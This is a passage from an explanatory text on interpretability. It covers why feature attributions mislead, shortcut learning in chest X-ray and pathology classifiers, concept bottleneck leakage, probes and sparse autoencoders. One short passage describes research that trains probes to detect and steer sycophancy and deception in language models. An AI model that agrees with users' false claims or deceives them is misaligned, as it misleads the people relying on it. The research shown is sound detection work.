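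For two Black students with low predictions, the program raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, which shows that the network used race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignored race, because it is only one of many ways to change the prediction.

One counterfactual also gives an applicant little information about the cases between it and their own. If the search guarantees that no closer case gets a different decision, the applicant learns that any smaller change would have left the decision the same. Most programs search by trial and error, so they can't guarantee this.

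### Why an attribution is not a causal effect

A feature attribution describes only the model's output. An applicant who reads that two years at their address raised their predicted risk may wrongly conclude that staying longer would make them a safer borrower, when the weight behind the attribution may reflect age and income rather than the address. Counterfactuals have a similar problem because they change one feature and hold the rest fixed. Someone who waits eight years will also be eight years older, probably with a different income and payment record.

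Even an accurate attribution can suggest a false cause. For the pneumonia networks of the 1990s, it would probably have shown asthma as protective, when the protection came from intensive care. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference. Reading these associations as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which seldom hold.

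### The impossibility theorem

An attribution does not even show how the classifier's own output would respond to a change in the feature. For the classifier with the $5,000 limit, suppose 40% of the reference population asked for more than $5,000, so the average output is 0.4. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the average, so a request for $9,000 gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Changing that request to $8,900 or $9,100 would not change the output. A request for $5,001 also gets 0.6, but lowering it by one dollar would reverse the decision.

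Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem assumes that the attribution method is:

- complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the reference population
- linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets what its own function would get alone

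SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that have any behaviour of interest near the case and are piecewise linear further away. Ordinary neural networks meet this assumption. Some of the reference population must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

The idea behind the proof can be shown with one feature. If only that feature affects the output, the two conditions make its attribution equal to the output at the applicant's value minus the average output. Someone can draw the output curve near the applicant in any shape, rising or falling, and then change the curve farther away until the average produces whatever attribution they want. Two classifiers can therefore both give loan size an attribution of 0.6, even though near the applicant one classifier's output rises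 with loan size and the other's falls.

Now suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

guaranteed chance of being right if it rises + guaranteed chance of being right if it falls ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. SHAP meets the theorem's conditions, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from SHAP's output. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions at once, which is a different claim.

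The guarantee covers the worst model in the class, and attributions may work better on real classifiers. For a linear model, for example, they do show how the output responds to each feature. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three made up of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and checked whether the attributions could be used to predict that change. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they depend only on how the model behaves near the case being explained. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

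Günther and colleagues reach a compatible result with a different argument. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone doesn't. SHAP values are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are informative if the function's slope can't change too abruptly. Even for a GAM, a SHAP value gives only the height of a feature's curve at one point, relative to the curve's average. If the curve can have any number of steps, this height reveals nothing about the predictions for other applicants. So an attribution tells you more when it comes with evidence that the classifier is simple or smooth near the case.

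### Asking the classifier directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues suggest is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the classifier on changed cases until the answer is clear. They work out how many runs it takes to find out whether the output reacts to a feature. With n random changes to one feature, the chance of detecting a reaction is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range searched, ε is the smallest reaction that matters and L is the steepest slope the classifier can have. For δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, with no false alarms. The cost climbs steeply when several features change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, about 20,000 runs are needed for a chance above 90%. The user also needs to know L, which is hard to establish for a large network.

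The reporters who investigated Rotterdam's welfare model did something similar when they changed one trait at a time. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses the same principle in a benchmark that turns each explanation into five predictions, each pairing an edit to the case with the category the explanation implies. About half of the predictions from a random explanation should be correct.

### Which methods did best in 2026?

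Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared several methods on artificial tables, where the rule that produced the labels was known. Each table had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label, and a neural network learned to predict it. The scores below are average rank correlations between a method's attributions and the contributions calculated from the true rule:

| Rule behind the labels | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Katakam's method |
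|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Curves and a few products | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mostly products of features | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

LIME does well where the relationship is linear and poorly where features interact. SHAP does better, but on the last table it still gave half of the total credit to features that had no effect on the labels. SHAP may have described the network accurately, because the networks on the two harder tables had fitted their training labels perfectly, including the random errors, and may have used those features. Testing an explanation against the true rule can't show whether the explanation or the model is wrong. Katakam also designed the method that came first.

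On two real datasets, one about income and one about credit card default, Katakam averaged each method's attributions into a single ranking of features, blanked out the top features and retrained the network. The top features were of similar importance whichever method ranked them. The choice of method may therefore make little difference when choosing which features matter overall.

The direction of an effect seems harder to get right than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested classifiers that read features taken from inside a language model, changing 116 of these features one at a time and comparing the effects with the attributions. For a linear classifier, SHAP had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction,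 so they were a better guide to it than SHAP.

Such comparisons also depend on the measure of faithfulness. Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains "prize" or "winner", and an explanation of why it flagged a message containing both names only "prize". The filter still flags the message if a tester deletes everything except "prize", or if the tester deletes only "prize". The explanation therefore passes the first test and fails the second. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that neither test is correct in general, and that people should choose a test based on what the explanation is for.

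### Attributions for narrow tasks

The case for attributions is strongest in debugging. A leaked feature, such as the lender's debt-collector column, will probably appear near the top of many attributions, where a developer can spot it. A misleading attribution does little harm, since the developer can test it by removing the column and retraining the model. Günther and colleagues agree that their negative results may matter less for debugging and exploring data than for legal or safety-critical decisions. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also accept the tools for debugging but reject using them to explain black boxes to users. They would rather have experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results.

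A refused applicant can't retrain the model, so a misleading explanation does more harm. US lenders must give such applicants the main reasons for a refusal, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, so each gets 2, while the late payment gets 3 and the inquiries get 2.5. A notice with two reasons would therefore list the late payment and the inquiries, and omit the short history and high credit use.

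Yet correcting the figure for credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the notice. If that figure was a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it. The lender could instead rank each feature by the effect of correcting it alone, which takes one run of the classifier per feature. But if either a short history or high credit use were enough to trigger the whole penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, and both would rank at the bottom.

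## Can explanations show that a classifier is right for the wrong reason?

The people who oversee a classifier worry that it may get its answers right for a reason that will not hold where they plan to use it. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where the classifier is meant to work. The lender's debt-collector column is one, because no new applicant has an entry in it. Researchers also call relying on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to numbers.

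A reviewer can go through the columns of a table and ask where each one came from, but an image has no such list of features. A network that classifies chest X-rays receives every pixel, including those that show text in the corner, the edge of the frame and any tubes in the patient, and it may learn to use any of them.

### Why held-out cases hide a shortcut

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, built shortcuts into their training data on purpose. For one test they took microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer from two hospitals. Slides from hospital A look pink and slides from hospital B more purple. They picked 1,000 images in these proportions:

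| | Healthy | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (pink) | 490 | 10 |
| Hospital B (purple) | 10 | 490 |

A rule that uses only the tint classifies 980 of these images correctly. If the researchers hold back a fifth of the images for testing, the rule scores about 98% on those too, because they have the same mix. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds, it would score 50%.

The network did almost exactly this. It correctly classified 99.0% of the 200 held-out images, but only 55.3% of a balanced set of 6,800 and 9.2% of the worst of the four groups. Its only two mistakes on the held-out images were the only two images from one of the rare groups, which was a hint of the problem. But few people would investigate two mistakes in 200, and they would also need to know which hospital each image came from.

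### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the same problem in data that nobody had rigged. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH and tested it on new patients:

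| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either alone. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from the NIH, so in most of the pairs that the AUC compares, the network could pick the pneumonia image by recognizing the hospital. A rule that ranked the images only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

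A second network, trained only to recognize the hospital, correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. The strongest cue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right, but covering the tokens would have left the other cues in place.

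This shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital. To test whether it did, the researchers drew new training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When both rates were 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. So the better the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

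Training and using a network at a single hospital would not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues later worked out that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

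### How researchers exposed the COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. On images from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

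The researchers tested two less troubling explanations for this drop. Simpler models might have learned less about the source of the images, but they did no better in Valencia. The disease might also have been more visible in images chosen for papers, but the drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

To find out what the networks used instead, they began with heatmaps. A heatmap is a feature attribution for an image that colours each area to show its part in the prediction. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19: the image's edges, the outline of the heart, the left-right markers or arrows drawn on the image.

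Next, the researchers trained image-generating networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of the disease. They also added and removed markers and changed the brightness at the borders. The COVID-19 networks reliably put the altered images in the opposite category.

Finally, they edited images by hand. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show that the prediction changes when only the suspected cue changes.

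DeGrave and colleagues also explain why a good score at a new hospital may not rule out shortcuts. Their networks could recognize a patient's sex in both collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could gain accuracy in each by recognizing men. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over between the collections. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They measured the loss in performance at new hospitals directly, but they inferred the role of shared shortcuts from what the networks could recognize.

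### What if the user doesn't know what to look for?

Markers and arrows are easy to recognize as irrelevant once a heatmap highlights them. Other demonstrations are just as persuasive, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' use of LIME to show that a network recognized wolves by the snow behind them. But in such cases somebody usually has a good idea of the fault already, and the published image is the one that shows it best.

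Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on networks with known faults. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one category, then added the same artefact to new images from other categories. They counted a network as relying on the artefact if it switched its prediction to the first category for more than 85% of these new images, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

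They tried three kinds of explanation:

- heatmaps, made with four methods based on gradients
- concept scores, for which the user supplies examples of a concept, such as images with a tag, and a program measures how strongly the network's output depends on it
- lists of the training images that had most influence on a prediction

To score the heatmaps, the researchers compared each one with an ideal heatmap that highlights the tag and nothing else. A similarity of 1 means that the two are identical, above 0.75 is high, and unrelated images usually score close to 0. All the images in this comparison had a tag:

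| Method | Bone age, shortcut network | Bone age, sound network | Dog breeds, shortcut network | Dog breeds, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether the network relied on it or ignored it, so a viewer could learn very little from a bright tag. For dog breeds the two columns are nearly the same, and with plain gradients the sound network's heatmaps matched the ideal better. None of the four methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

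The results were also poor for images without a tag, which may be the only images a user has. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of such images do not reveal the shortcut. For bone age, the two networks' heatmaps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods. But two sound networks might differ as much, and a user normally has only one network.

Concept scores did better in one respect, revealing the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them without raising false alarms on sound networks, but they missed the blur. If the user tested only medical concepts, the scores were similar for the shortcut network and the sound one. The lists of influential training images contained more tagged images when the network relied on the tag, but only if the user asked about a tagged image.

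The researchers then gave the dog-breed networks to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had heard about the possible shortcuts beforehand and others had not. The table gives median ratings:

| Explanation | Not told, sound | Not told, shortcut | Told, sound | Told, shortcut |
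|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Explanations made people a little more cautious about the faulty networks, but the median rating fell below the midpoint only for people who knew about the shortcuts and also saw concept scores. A rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty network. The participants were not doctors looking at X-rays, so experts might do better in their own field, but they would see the same misleading heatmaps.

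### Information that people can't see

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They objected that the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret and can't be compared across kinds of explanation. Instead, they tested whether a second classifier could detect from an explanation if the network being explained relied on a shortcut. For each artefact, they used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

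Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the second classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98.7% on the other. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for images that had no artefact and came from an unaffected category. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

The two papers are compatible, because one is mainly about what people notice and the other about what the heatmaps contain. The second classifier also had an advantage that no real user has, because it learned from dozens of networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. Somebody had to know the shortcut to train it, so a hospital with one network and no list of its faults couldn't do the same. The result would be more useful if a classifier trained on some shortcuts could detect others, or if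 the method worked as well on medical images as on simple shapes.

### Comparing images with and without the suspected cue

Anyone who already suspects a shortcut can test for it without a heatmap. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. A network that relies on drains would detect the condition in patients already being treated and miss it in those who have just arrived. Like the asthma pattern, this shortcut results from medical care. It may work at every hospital, so testing at a new site may not expose it.

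To check this, researchers can measure accuracy separately for images with and without a drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* whose AUC was 0.940 with drains and only 0.770 without. They also tested MedCLIP, a newer network that learned from X-rays and medical reports, by training small classifiers on its activations. The gap was much smaller for these classifiers, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

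This may not mean that MedCLIP relies less on drains. People labelled drains only in images that showed a collapsed lung, and another network labelled the rest. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found that three had a drain but were labelled as having none. Such errors mix the two groups and could hide part of the gap. The method also requires somebody to think of drains and then label thousands of images.

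Editing an image avoids the need for two groups of patients, since everything else about the patient can stay the same. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that follows a written instruction to add a finding, such as fluid in the lungs, to a real X-ray. Two radiology readers judged 800 edited images and found 93% realistic. For the six findings the researchers kept, 89% to 99% of the images showed the requested finding.

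The researchers took normal X-rays, added one finding at a time and ran four existing networks on the edited images. In all four, adding one finding also raised the predictions for others. For example, adding a lung mass raised one network's (Ark+) predictions for every tested finding by 20 to 58 percentiles. The networks may have learned that patients who have one problem often have several. This is true of hospital patients in general, but it is a poor reason to diagnose a specific problem such as a hernia.

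Some of these rises may be correct, however, because the program can change more than the user asks for. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most findings, and in 92% of those with added fluid. A network that predicts an enlarged heart in those images is right. The program may also make changes that no reader can see. This makes the results harder to interpret than those from pasting in a tag, where the researchers know exactly which pixels they changed.

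Training a network on edited images as well as real ones reduced the effect. Its AUC rose by 3% to 19% on new images from the same sources, and by 1% to 11% for five of the six findings on images from other sources. But Cooke and colleagues had added only one finding to each image, and the new network learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction, tending to score a finding too low when another was present.

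### Tracing a shortcut to a part of the network

Some researchers look inside the network for the part that responds to the irrelevant cue. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined a type of network that cuts an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to determine how much information to take from each patch. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one of the 144 heads concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and hardly changed in the others.

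So the head does respond to the text, but that doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it. In a version trained to diagnose X-rays, switching off the head changed 4.9% of the predictions for affected images and 5.2% for the others. Switching off three suspicious heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. If these heads carried a shortcut based on text, predictions for the affected images should have changed more often than those for the others.

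Muhumuza and Kalenzi take this as evidence that other parts of the network carry the same information, and that output tests can't detect the problem. That is possible, but the results fit equally well with a network that detects the text but doesn't use it. They first found the head in a network trained on ordinary photographs, where it can't have been a medical shortcut and may have responded only to strong contrast. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test of whether the network relies on the text.

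### Searching for shortcuts that nobody suspects

The tests for drains, tags and corner text all start with someone suspecting that the classifier relies on those features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for text classifiers. Its main example is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is a sign of contradiction, probably because people asked to write a contradicting sentence often used it.

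The search works in four steps:

1. A language model reads 5,000 examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program runs the code on the examples and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, first in one part of the data and then again in another.
3. A language model rewrites texts so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same, and a second model checks the rewriting.
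4. The program measures whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

The last two steps matter because a classifier may not use a pattern that exists in the data. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, the edits confirmed that a classifier built on the language model BERT used nine and one built on RoBERTa used six. One of the strongest patterns in the data was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its label by about 10, yet neither classifier relied on it.

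The search also worked on a classifier for toxic comments. Six of the ten patterns it found contained words for identity groups, and together they covered six of the eight groups that people had labelled in the data. A simpler search for the ten most telling single words found only insults. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to rebalance the training data and retrained the classifier's last layer. Accuracy in its worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as an earlier team had achieved with labels made by hand.

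This is good evidence that a program can find shortcuts that nobody has named, but only those that fit in a line of code. It would miss a classifier's preference for a certain topic or writing style. The edits are also imperfect, since 94 of 100 rewritten texts kept the correct label in a check.

Nobody can write "a purple tint" or "a collarbone near the top" as a rule about words, so people checking image classifiers need other ways to spot possible faults. One way is to make heatmaps for a whole dataset and have a program group the similar ones. If most heatmaps for "horse" highlight the animal but one group highlights a corner, a person can look at that group and may find that its photos all have a copyright tag. Delzer and Bender mention an earlier classifier with this fault.

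They tested the grouping method on their own planted shortcuts and got reliable results only for the simplest one, the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. For a watermark that varied in strength, only 20% of the images in one of the rare groups they identified belonged there. In photos where hair colour was correlated with gender, they couldn't find the gender groups. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on plots after trying many settings. They also knew the shortcuts in advance, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

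Yet the method turned up two features that were linked to the labels by accident. Some of the images of healthy tissue had a black bar across them, and the heatmaps for the hair photos fell into groups by background colour. Delzer and Bender didn't test how far the networks relied on either feature, so these remain suspicions, but a search is meant to produce suspicions of this kind.

A program can also reveal possible flaws in a classifier by editing images until the prediction changes, without the user telling it what to edit. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, a network had to tell smiling faces from others, and every photo had a watermark that was usually bolder if the person smiled. To change the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", the program sometimes changed the mouth and sometimes only darkened the watermark. A person who sees the second kind of edit can notice that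 something is wrong even if they hadn't suspected the watermark. However, the program can only make edits that its image generator can produce, and the person still has to recognize which edits shouldn't affect the prediction.

The same edits can help repair the network. If the mouth hasn't changed, the edited photo goes back into the training data as "not smiling", which weakens the link between bold watermarks and smiles. This method had the highest average accuracy across the four groups in six of nine tests. On the tissue images, it raised that average from 55.3% to 78.7%. A different repair, which penalizes the network for reacting to the tint, reached 81.3%, but it requires knowing which hospital each image came from. On a second version of the tissue data, where the tint was less strongly linked to the label, the editing method brought no improvement.

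Bender helped develop the editing method, and the tests used a network trained on balanced data instead of a human expert. A real expert would have to judge thousands of edited images. It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked, because the held-out images contain few exceptions to the shortcut. With two images per rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Confirming a shortcut is easier than finding one

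If someone can name the suspected cue, the clearest test is to add or remove it while keeping the rest of the case the same. Where the labels are reliable, comparing accuracy on cases with and without the cue is a reasonable substitute. Concept scores can also help. A heatmap of a single image is weak evidence, even for a cue the user has in mind, because it may highlight something that does not affect the network's output.

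Far fewer procedures can find a shortcut that nobody suspects. A test at a new hospital can reveal that something is wrong, but not what, and it will miss any shortcut that also works there. Grouped heatmaps, edits guided by the classifier and searches for patterns in text can all suggest causes the user hadn't thought of. So can looking through the raw images, which is how Zech and colleagues found the reversed colours. Someone who knows the field then has to recognize that the cue is irrelevant, and a direct edit is needed to confirm that the classifier uses it. A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the classifier is sound, because each method can find only the kinds of shortcut it can express.

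## Can people understand the features a neural network builds for itself?

Covering a hospital tag or rewriting a sentence tests a network through its inputs. People can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes from those inputs on the way to an answer. The last layer is usually a linear classifier on the activations just before it. For two categories, it computes

log-odds = intercept + w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + …

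This has the same form as the lender's logistic regression, and anyone with a copy of the network can look up every weight. But w₂₁₇ applies to activation 217, which has no descriptive name like "missed payments", the feature the lender's model weighted at 0.8. A reader can see that this activation added 1.4 to the log-odds for one X-ray, but not whether it responded to fluid in the lungs or the make of the scanner.

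One way to find out what an activation represents is to collect the images or texts that give it the highest values and look for what they share. In language models this often fails, because a single activation tends to respond to many unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a network represents more features than it has activations, by giving each feature its own combination of many activations, called a direction. If so, a name should describe a direction rather than a single activation. People can choose the names before training, search a trained network for the direction of one concept, or have a program split the activations into thousands of features and name those.

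### Concept bottleneck models

People name the intermediate features of a concept bottleneck model before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 36,369 knee X-rays to grade osteoarthritis. The first part of the model predicts clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and the second part predicts the grade from those concepts alone. Another model identifies birds from attributes such as wing colour. On both tasks, the models were about as accurate as networks trained to predict the label directly from the image.

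A radiologist who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that value, and the second part of the model then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy improved significantly when people could correct the concepts this way. Each correction applies only to that case and does not change the model itself.

Somebody has to label the concepts for every training image, and the designers have to decide how much these labels count:

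loss = loss on the final label + λ × loss on the concepts

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used a λ of 1 for the X-rays, with ten concepts, but 0.01 for the birds, with 112 concepts and 200 species. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even if its wings were hidden. A network could predict these labels by recognizing the species first and then filling in its attributes, the reverse of what a reader would assume.

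### Leakage through the concepts

The best-known weakness of these models is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the label that the concept doesn't contain. Suppose every X-ray in a small set shows bone spurs, and the model outputs 0.95 for "bone spurs" on the severe cases and 0.85 on the mild ones. A reader takes both numbers as a yes, but the second part of the model can use the difference to separate severe cases from mild ones. If a radiologist corrects both values to 1, that difference disappears and the model's grading may become less accurate.

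In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that concept values carry such extra information and that the obvious remedies don't fully work. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognize men and stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leaked information doesn't lower accuracy, so test scores don't reveal it. Rounding every concept to yes or no removes the decimals, but some leakage remains, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

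Designers can test for leakage, which occurs when a model's concept values carry information beyond the concepts themselves. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels, so that each training image gets the concepts of another image, and retrains the model. With ten categories, a model that relies only on the meaning of its concepts should then be right 10% of the time, and any accuracy above that is due to leakage. A second test replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. Accuracy should stay the same or rise, and a fall suggests that the model relied on other information in the values. The paper's own design showed no leakage in these tests.

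A good leakage score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. The basic design scored 0.052, the worst of four designs 0.108 and the best 0.002. But the best-scoring design predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so those concepts don't explain the label it predicts.

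*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary, because the list of concepts is rarely complete. If ten concepts don't determine the grade, a model that uses only those ten will be less accurate. The point about accuracy is fair, but the radiologist would be better served by a separate number marked "other" than by a "bone spurs" score that also carries information about severity.

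### Directions for single concepts

A person with an ordinary trained network can search it for one concept at a time. The simplest method takes examples with the concept and examples without it, records the network's activations for both, and subtracts one average from the other:

direction = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (3, 1) for striped animals and (1, 2) for plain ones. Subtracting the plain average from the striped one gives the direction (2, −1). A new image with activations (2.5, 1) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The striped average scores 5 and the plain average 0, so the new image is closer to the striped ones. A logistic regression can also learn a direction from the same examples. Both kinds of small classifier are called probes. Researchers trained probes on MedCLIP's activations to look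 for collapsed lungs.

The direction a probe finds depends on the examples as much as on the network. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) looked for sycophancy, defined as a model agreeing with a user's false claim. If the model had disagreed in all the contrasting examples, the probe could have learned to detect agreement instead. To prevent this, 29% of the contrasting examples showed the model honestly agreeing with a user who was right.

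Bajwa and Poesio also tested whether adding each direction to the activations changed the model's answers. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the better detector, but the difference of averages affected the model more. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The direction that best detects a behaviour therefore may not be the one that does most to produce it.

### Sparse autoencoders

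Both methods so far need a person to think of the concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a small network that re-expresses another network's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. A common version of its loss is

loss = Σ (activation − rebuilt activation)² + λ × Σ |feature value|

The second term is the lasso penalty again, applied to the feature values for each input rather than to a model's weights. Suppose a layer's two activations are 3 and 4 for some text, and the SAE has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so the loss is lower when the SAE uses the single feature.

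Real SAEs are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some on a layer of a small language model. These had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations in the layer. About 80 to 320 features were active at once, depending on the setting.

The features still come without names. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure for naming them. A language model receives some texts for which a feature is high and some for which it is low, and describes what the first group has in common. The descriptions include "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". A language model can then label further texts by whether they fit a description, and a program checks how well these labels match the feature's values.

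### Do the named features make better classifiers?

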